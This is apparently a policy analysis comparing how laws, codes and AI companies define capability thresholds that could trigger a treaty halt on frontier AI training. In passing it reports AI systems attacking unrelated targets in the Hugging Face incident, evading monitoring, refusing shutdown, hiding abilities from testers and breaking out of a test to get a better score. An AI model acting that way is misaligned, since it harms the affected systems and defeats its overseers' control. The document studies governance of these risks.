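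Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the closer match could make compliance easier for large developers. The match also shows that two jurisdictions with no authority over each other can agree on one definition. But New York gave up most of what made its law stronger, and governments negotiating a treaty could easily do the same.

The amendment also changed which companies count as large. The original act set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing power, while the amended act uses California's revenue test. Revenue would be a poor measure for a treaty because a government laboratory can train a powerful model without selling anything.

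### The European code

The EU went furthest in specifying risk categories. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its description of loss of control includes self-replication, deception, power-seeking and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems, several of which the companies leave out of their main thresholds.

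Signing the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years, and suggested that the Commission explore other criteria, including capabilities.

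Signatories define their own tiers for each of the four risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far. Treaty drafters could borrow this forecasting requirement, since governments would need time to prepare for a halt.

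| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Company's own framework, with harm defined in law | Harm defined in law | Company's own framework, with harm defined in law | Categories in the text, with the company's own tiers |
| Dangers named | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | Weapons, unsupervised crimes | As in SB 53 | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation |
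| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 | No figure |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | No figure |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26, costing more than $100 million | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, under the AI Act |
| Who sets the capability level | Company | Company | Company | Company |

### OpenAI's two documents

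OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations in California and the EU, and keeps the older Preparedness Framework for its own practice. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework may use "different definitions of catastrophic risk" and that it does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

The legal document's harm figure comes from California, its descriptions of the four dangers closely follow the European code, and its capability tiers for weapons and cyberattacks largely repeat OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

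| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Written for | OpenAI's own decisions | Regulators in California and the EU |
| Deaths and injuries | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed |
| Financial harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| Scope of the figure | Not limited to one incident | A single incident |
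| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | The EU's four categories |
| Capability level that halts development | Critical, for cyberattacks | None |

An attack that killed 300 people and caused $5 billion in damage would count as catastrophic under OpenAI's legal document but would fall well short of severe harm under its Preparedness Framework. The lower threshold suits voters, who would regard 300 deaths as a disaster, while OpenAI uses the higher one to pick out the few dangers that justify its most expensive precautions. The legal document's casualty figure covers only deaths, although SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The document presents that figure as one example of severe harm, so the omission may be loose drafting rather than a narrower promise.

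The bigger problem is that OpenAI lowered the harm figure without lowering the capability levels. A model that could help bring about 60 deaths may be much less capable than one that could help bring about thousands, yet both documents describe nearly the same models. The virologist in the earlier example, who uses a model to make a known virus more quickly, could plausibly kill more than 50 people in an attack, but the model would still be in OpenAI's lowest tier. Either the levels are too high for the harm that California wants to prevent, or the harm figure had little influence on them. A treaty could have the same fault if governments negotiated a death threshold and then borrowed a company's capability levels.

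The documents also differ on AI research. The Preparedness Framework's Critical level includes a fivefold speed-up in research, but the legal document gives no figure. The legal document places self-improvement under loss of control, where the top tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts and can evade monitoring. A model that automated all of OpenAI's research but did not evade monitoring might reach Critical in the first document without clearly reaching the top tier in the second.

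OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level for cyberattacks is the part of its rules that most resembles a halt trigger, but it appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The legal document that OpenAI has designated as its framework under California's SB 53 makes continued development depend on acceptable risk, but it sets no capability level at which work must stop. Breaking the halt promise would therefore probably not violate the duty to follow that framework, though California might still have a case if OpenAI misled the public about keeping the promise.

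Legislators can make a company name a danger, but this does not produce a usable threshold for it. Under the European code, OpenAI's legal document has to cover harmful manipulation, a danger the company had dropped. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and describes no tiers, although the code requires measurable ones for all four risks. The EU's AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and may have seen more. Similarly, nuclear and radiological weapons appear in the title of their category, but its two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

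Astra exposed another weakness. The legal document's top cyber tier has the same wording as Critical, so Astra presumably reached it in September. Because the code requires a tier above the model's current level, OpenAI would have to write a fourth tier. Under a halt treaty, passing the highest tier would stop training instead.

### Enforcement so far

The most important case is California's action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models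 without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also alleges deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

OpenAI responded that it had published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California v. OpenAI* from the Digital Compliance Bureau, a compliance blog. No court has ruled on the allegations.

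Public nuisance is a much older and broader legal idea than a capability threshold. The incident fits SB 53's definitions poorly. A model attacked another company's systems, which is the kind of conduct the law describes, but nobody died and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The incident would count as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The European code would probably cover it more easily, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, regardless of the number of victims.

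Both state laws may also face a federal challenge. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Whether these laws can stop training

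None of these laws expressly lets a regulator stop a training run because a model has become too capable. SB 53's main sanction is a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 1 percent of the training cost a model had to reach to count as "frontier" under New York's original act. That act could have blocked a model's deployment, but it defined deployment to exclude training.

New York's amended law restricts development only through a filing requirement. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that lists its owners, offices and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid contribution to the regulator's costs.

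The European code comes closest to a halt clause. Signatories may "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they find its risks acceptable, but each company judges this by its own criteria. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model from the market, but it does not expressly let the Commission end training.

California considered a more direct tool in 2024. According to an analysis for the State Assembly, a draft of SB 1047 would have required operators of computer clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. The governor vetoed the bill. A treaty would need a similar way to stop a training run, whichever threshold it used.

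### What could work between states

Each of these laws depends on an authority above the companies, such as an attorney general, a court or the AI Office. A treaty has no such authority above governments, which affects the three methods differently.

An agreement that let each state write its own threshold would be the easiest to negotiate, because the parties would not have to agree on which dangers to cover or what level to set. It could produce useful reports, but it would fail as a halt trigger. A government that feared falling behind could set its threshold too high for any model to reach, or rewrite it just before a model crossed it, and nobody could fine that government.

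Someone has to apply a legal definition of harm by judging the risk. In New York, a court could have decided whether a risk was unreasonable, but the US and Chinese governments would each be inclined to find their own companies' risks reasonable. A numerical threshold for harm would work better after an incident, when governments can count the dead and estimate the damage, but it could not prevent the first disaster. Governments might also still argue about whether an AI model was responsible.

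Listing the dangers in the treaty text is the most promising method, because the parties can settle the list during negotiations and need no regulator to keep it in place. The European list is a better starting point than any single company's. Treaty drafters would still have to add a capability level and an agreed test for each danger. They could not copy these from California, New York or the EU, which all left that work to the companies.

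Each party could then pass the same thresholds into national law and have its own regulator enforce them, which would give every member state an authority over its developers. Governments would still need a way to check one another's regulators, especially when a regulator had to order a halt that its own government did not want.

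## Proposals that replace the companies' categories with other measures

Treaty drafters who find no usable capability level in existing law could instead limit the computing power that goes into a model, its score at predicting text, or how soon developers may use it for AI research. The limit on computing power comes from people who want a halt as soon as possible. The other two ideas come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own frameworks had been templates for earlier proposals.

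### A cap on training compute

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance to an international technical body. Smaller runs would need no approval.

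MIRI's proposed cap on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and a tenth of the EU's. Leading developers passed it years ago, so the halt would begin when the agreement took effect, whether or not any model had shown a dangerous capability. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it without risking extinction, war or misuse. A capability trigger might be too late to prevent it, because the first model to meet the trigger would already exist.

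MIRI's other reason is that the parties would not trust one another, and computing power is easier to check than capability. Large training runs need specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The draft would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use for a banned run.

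A fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, then in about four years a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. MIRI would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and let the technical body change the limits. But a research ban is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people can develop a better algorithm with very little hardware. MIRI concedes that new methods could undermine the agreement, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

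*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a milder version. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then shift most of the computing power they use for capabilities research to other uses. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing power, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

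Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement or the group's own Plan A.

This cap depends on deciding which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to evade it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest rule and the hardest to evade, but it would leave no separate allowance for safety research. Under the cap, states would argue about whether a project is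 safety research rather than whether a model is dangerous.

### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers to measure the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on November 22 that developers compare models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), the formula is:

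Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens))

P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always predicted the next token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, and one that always narrowed it to two equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI's published scores are the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that OpenAI measured them on computer code it had held out of training. The scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to more than 45 percent. The numerical gains are small, but over the same period OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation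 to expert-level hacking and solving open problems in mathematics.

Pachocki thinks that better prediction is the source of most of AI's other abilities. He admits that publishing the scores helps OpenAI's competitors, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that, under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools to monitor it. They would also agree on how to test models and check one another's safety claims. Pachocki did not propose a first limit.

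Perplexity would have advantages as a halt trigger. Developers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, without recruiting novices or having to get full performance from a model that underperforms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of December 4, says that developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. States might therefore be able to predict when a model will cross the threshold.

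Perplexity's main weakness is that it leaves out what a model learns through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The table gives figures from Kaplan's reply, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The index combines results from many tests, and a higher score means a more capable model.

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
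| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. That period included GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High for biology. A limit on these scores set a little beyond GPT-4's would probably have missed the first models that OpenAI thought might help a novice make a biological weapon. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may work better for current models than it would have in 2025.

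Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best such models overall. If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year's progress would take up to just under two years. The uncertainty range is 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to closed models, especially if companies put all their effort into other methods.

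A limit on loss would probably lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan's reply warns of this shift and says it could be more dangerous. The objection is serious because reinforcement learning is the stage OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face incident. A treaty would need a second limit for reinforcement learning, and that limit could not be based on perplexity.

Developers could also manipulate the measured loss. Suppose a model's prediction errors on a test text add up to 195, and the text is divided into 250 tokens. The model's loss is 195 ÷ 250, or 0.78, which is below a legal minimum of 0.80. If the developer uses longer tokens, so that the text has only 240, a model that predicts the whole text equally well has a loss of 0.81 and is legal. Dividing by the number of characters instead would prevent this. But a developer could still raise the loss by leaving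 material that resembles the test out of the training data. Each company currently measures loss with its own software, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the figures. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out data.

Even an honest score does not show how often a model is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this mathematically, and finds that a more confident model gets a better perplexity score only if its accuracy rises enough to match its added confidence. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right with 99 percent confidence, but gives the correct answer to the tenth a probability of only 0.1 percent. The second gets eight right and is always 60 percent confident. The first has a loss of 0.70 and the second 0.59, and since lower is better, the less accurate model gets the better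 score.

Despite these problems, perplexity has support outside OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to track and set limits around. Another METR employee, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. A limit on perplexity would account for those gains, which a fixed compute cap would miss.

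### OpenAI's essay of November 30

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted Pachocki's idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They would also require proof of adequate safeguards before models pass what OpenAI called "successive capability thresholds." Perplexity would measure a model's progress, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

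OpenAI has therefore kept the if-then form of its own framework, but it adds a common measure and proposes that every developer accept the same limit. Altman and Brockman argue that careful companies would otherwise fall behind. The proposal is still incomplete as a halt trigger because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

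According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. The second and third measures are close to the loss-of-control and research-automation thresholds that companies already have, so Anthropic would keep much of the existing list but measure it jointly.

### A waiting period

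Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to limit how quickly each model can help build the next. In September he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

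Amodei's November essay proposes a specific rule, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to separate ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code that filters data, from models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

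As a trigger, this proposal would take effect whenever a developer finished a much stronger model. It would halt one use of that model for a set time and leave everything else running. Nobody would first have to show that the model was dangerous, so the ambiguous test results that troubled Anthropic in February would matter less.

The wait would have a larger effect as progress sped up. The table shows the longest possible delay, assuming that nobody can start work on the next generation until the newest model is allowed to help. The generation lengths of 20 weeks and four weeks come from OpenAI's definition of its Critical level for self-improvement, and eight weeks is the pace of the hypothetical laboratory described earlier.

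| Time per model generation without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 1.1 times as long | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 weeks | 1.25 times | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 4 weeks | 1.5 times | 3.1 times | 4.2 times |

The real delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from the AI Futures Project's model, and the group stresses that they are very uncertain.

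The rule also depends on how "significantly" is defined. If the wait applied only to large jumps, a developer could avoid it by making many small ones, as with an uplift threshold whose baseline moves. Deciding how much better a new model was would again require a measure of capability. A developer might also put an unfinished model to work and say that training had not ended. Outsiders would find this very difficult to check, though evaluators embedded in the company could watch how staff used each model.

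Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait. As an experiment, it will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days after training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow. The company also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland estimates that a permanent 14-day wait would postpone full research automation by about two weeks, while the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued.

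Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait and wants a complete stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI is six Claude generations of self-improvement away from a critical level, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks at most. His criticism of how little time this gains is fair, but the experiment could still show whether a company can enforce such a rule on its own staff, which states would need to know before adopting it.

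### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei offers his proposals as an alternative to a halt. In September he wrote that pacing does not mean stopping training. In November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and developers can build it safely. He would seek coordination with China while keeping controls on chip exports.

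The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, the group would favor resuming as slowly as possible without losing the lead, which makes its position less absolute than Häggström's.

Much of the disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and colleagues think getting the risk very low would take many years, even with help from AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down long enough alone. Both sides could agree on the size of the lead and still disagree about whether the world needs a treaty.

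Neither side can show how long the research will take. Amodei runs a company that would lose a great deal in a pause, but he is right that a pause would be harder to arrange than a waiting period. The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about the consequences of failure. If a year or two is not enough, a country that has planned only for domestic pacing will have little time to negotiate. By contrast, states that prepared a halt they did not need could decide not to use it.

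Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. They would start with domestic rules and then try to extend them abroad.

Amodei also still supports capability thresholds. According to Lifland, he favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, whereas the AI Futures Project would rather cap compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have both concluded that limits should also bind their competitors, but neither proposes removing capability from the rules.

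### The harm that justifies stopping

Capability categories name the harm that a halt would prevent, which none of the other measures can do. A minister can explain to the public why training should stop when a model can help a novice start an epidemic. If training stops because a score has fallen from 0.80 to 0.79, the minister would have to explain what models with a score of 0.79 can do, which testers would first have to find out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

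Naming the harm also helps to decide the response, since filters that prevent misuse may not contain a model that is trying to escape. Two models with the same perplexity could pose these different dangers, and a compute cap would apply to both in the same way.

General measures can also miss specialised models. A model trained on genetic sequences might help design a virus while using far less computing power than MIRI's limit, and its perplexity score, which measures how well it predicts computer code, would be meaningless. A treaty that relied only on compute or perplexity would allow that model, even though preventing biological weapons is one of the few aims that nearly all the companies, legislators and scientists share.

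## Whether states should bind themselves to company thresholds

The most detailed wording available for defining dangerous capabilities in a halt treaty comes from the companies that would have to stop. Governments that adopted this wording unchanged would save a lot of drafting, but they would also adopt the companies' priorities.

### What the companies' work is worth

The companies know their models best, and outside testers often see a model only when it is nearly finished, if at all. Karnofsky argued in a Carnegie Endowment primer that voluntary commitments might be the fastest way to learn how to run such tests, and warned that many early attempts could look ill-conceived within a year or two, as some now do. A treaty conference that started from scratch would probably repeat the same mistakes, which could then affect training around the world.

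Companies have also applied their thresholds to real models, from Claude Opus 4 to Astra, and this exposed faults that nobody would have found by reading the text. For instance, Anthropic's uplift limit may have been impossible to reach. Negotiators can study these failures, but most of the experience comes from American companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

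The if-then form also has a diplomatic advantage. As Karnofsky pointed out, people can accept it without agreeing on whether the danger is close. A government that expects a capability soon gets a rule in time, while one that doubts it will ever appear expects to pay for little more than testing. This advantage was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because a state that today signed a treaty that used OpenAI's Critical level would know that a model had already reached it.

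Finally, a company that has published a threshold can hardly tell a government that the threshold is unworkable. This argument is fairly strong against OpenAI, which showed in 2026 that it could stop and restart large training runs, but weaker against Anthropic, which has already called its own thresholds ambiguous. Companies can also revise a framework before negotiators use it, so a government that wants to hold a company to its published thresholds should cite a dated version.

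### The conflict of interest

Newman and colleagues, who study AI security at the University of California, Berkeley, object that no company should be the only judge of its own product. For food and drugs, governments set up independent bodies to decide how much risk is tolerable and to enforce the rules. When Google's cyberattack alert went off in 2025, the group found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it, and what to do next. They don't think industry bodies solve the problem, because frontier developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding. A review of the current Google DeepMind policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly finds that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

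A company's conflict of interest is a reason to check its work rather than to throw it away. Regulators, for example, use the results of trials that drug companies run themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been stricter than a cynic would expect, since both applied stronger protections to models that they could not show to be dangerous. But those protections were much less burdensome than a halt, so they are weak evidence of how a company would behave at a halt trigger.

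### What happened when banks measured their own risk

Banking regulators have tried something similar on a large scale. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Riskier assets require more capital. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree on common standards, published Basel II. It allowed large banks to calculate much of this risk with their own models if their supervisors approved. The reasoning was similar to the case for company thresholds in that banks knew their borrowers better than any regulator did. But capital is expensive, so banks also had a reason to rate their assets as safe.

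In 2013 the committee checked the results by giving a group of large banks the same hypothetical trading portfolio. The capital they calculated for it ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. The committee also asked 32 banks to assess the same governments, companies and other banks as borrowers. Differences in modelling alone could move a reported capital ratio of 10 percent by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, although 22 of the banks were within 1 point. Manipulation does not explain all the variation in risk weights. Across the banks' actual loans, the committee attributed up to three quarters of it to real differences between the assets.

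In 2017 the committee limited how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own model. Under the "output floor", a bank's total of risk-weighted assets (each asset multiplied by a measure of its risk) must be at least 72.5 percent of the total given by the regulators' standard formula. Suppose the standard formula gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €50 billion. With a minimum capital requirement of 8 percent, the bank would need €4 billion under its own model. The floor raises the total to €72.5 billion and the requirement to €5.8 billion. The bank can still use its model, but estimates below the floor no longer reduce the capital it needs.

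| | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | €100 billion | €8 billion |
| Bank's own model | €50 billion | €4 billion |
| Bank's own model with the floor | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

The committee also barred banks from using their most flexible models for loans to large companies and other banks. These borrowers default so rarely that there is too little data to test a model. AI catastrophes are rarer still, so this part of the precedent counts most strongly against letting companies estimate the risk themselves.

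A halt treaty could set its own floor. Companies would continue to run their own tests, but a sufficiently worrying result on a common test would count as crossing the threshold, whatever the company concluded. States would have to develop that test first, because AI has nothing comparable to the standard formula the bank regulators already had when they set their floor.

Small errors also matter less under capital rules. A bank that is somewhat too optimistic holds somewhat too little capital, whereas a small error near a halt trigger can determine whether training stops at all. Countries also apply Basel standards at their own pace. The European Union began phasing in the floor in January 2025, more than seven years after the committee agreed on it, and halt triggers for frontier AI will be needed sooner than that.

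### Who gave the companies a mandate

Even an honest and competent company has no authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds as well as check them. They cite a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best ways to reduce systemic risks, but added that the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties identified them.

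A defender of the companies could answer that governments would supply the mandate by ratifying the treaty, just as legislatures regularly give legal force to technical standards drafted by industry engineers, with little objection. That answer works well for the technical parts of a threshold, such as how long to give a model on a hacking task, but poorly for the amount of harm. One of OpenAI's two documents puts the line at more than 50 deaths and the other at thousands, and expertise in machine learning can't show which is right.

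Wider consultation does not necessarily produce a better halt trigger either. The Berkeley researchers drew up their own thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Governments have good reasons to regulate all three, but few would halt AI training worldwide over a biased model. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed-door session in Athens at which 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify unacceptable risks. They came from governments, universities, civil society and industry, including frontier AI companies. A group like this represents more interests than a company does, but voters did not choose its members.

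### Levels that depend on the available safeguards

Companies may also set their thresholds at levels where they expect to be able to meet the requirements. This is hard to prove, but there is some evidence. Anthropic narrowed a security standard in the month it first had to meet it. Pistillo, who collected researchers' criticisms of the early frameworks, noted that Anthropic's 2024 policy had not yet defined the thresholds that would require its next level of protection. The company had described the levels it could soon meet and deferred the harder ones.

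*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), Chinese guidance for models whose weights anyone can download, gives the best defence of tying threshold levels to safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, one of China's leading developers. They argue that a closed model can have a higher threshold because its developer can monitor users, block accounts and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this, and a skilled team can remove the safety training and pass the result on to people who could not have removed it themselves. An open model should therefore have a lower threshold for the same ability.

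That reasoning is sound, but it means that the American companies' levels are set for models that stay on the company's servers, so they are not neutral descriptions of danger. If a treaty applied OpenAI's High level to every developer, the level could be too lenient for many of the best Chinese models, whose developers publish the weights. Testing would also have to change. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could get out of an open model by training it further, rather than what the model does on the day of release.

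Their approach also lets the threshold depend on how well a society can withstand the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model could then be acceptable in a well-protected country and unacceptable in a poorly protected one. But a downloaded model crosses borders easily, so a treaty would have to protect the less prepared countries too, or help them prepare.

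### Whether the thresholds are too American

The remaining objection is that a treaty based on these frameworks would impose American companies' ideas on everyone else. Some Chinese commentators distrust the companies' motives. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Anthropic's appeal to slow AI down a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The article itself reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, described advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably object to letting the makers of those models write the rules.

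The categories do not seem to be specifically American, since Chinese texts on the subject use similar ones. One reason for the similarity is that the Chinese writers have read the American texts. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which provides the basis for safety research at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes "yellow lines" that give early warning before a model reaches a red line, and presents them as a way to "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's.

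The laboratory and Concordia AI turned this into a full Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that the framework has detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. According to Tse and colleagues, the second version also has red lines for chemical risks and large-scale persuasion and manipulation.

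China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a separate, official document that TC260, a national standards committee, publishes under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it was not binding but contained a rubric for grading risks, which regulators in each sector were supposed to adapt. The 2024 version already included the loss-of-control scenario, in which future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first.

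Chinese official language became more concrete in 2026. President Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test and into real systems to get a better score. The last case closely resembles the Hugging Face incident. The framework also calls for research into consensus norms for catastrophic AI risks, which is about as close as a Chinese official text comes to inviting talks on a threshold.

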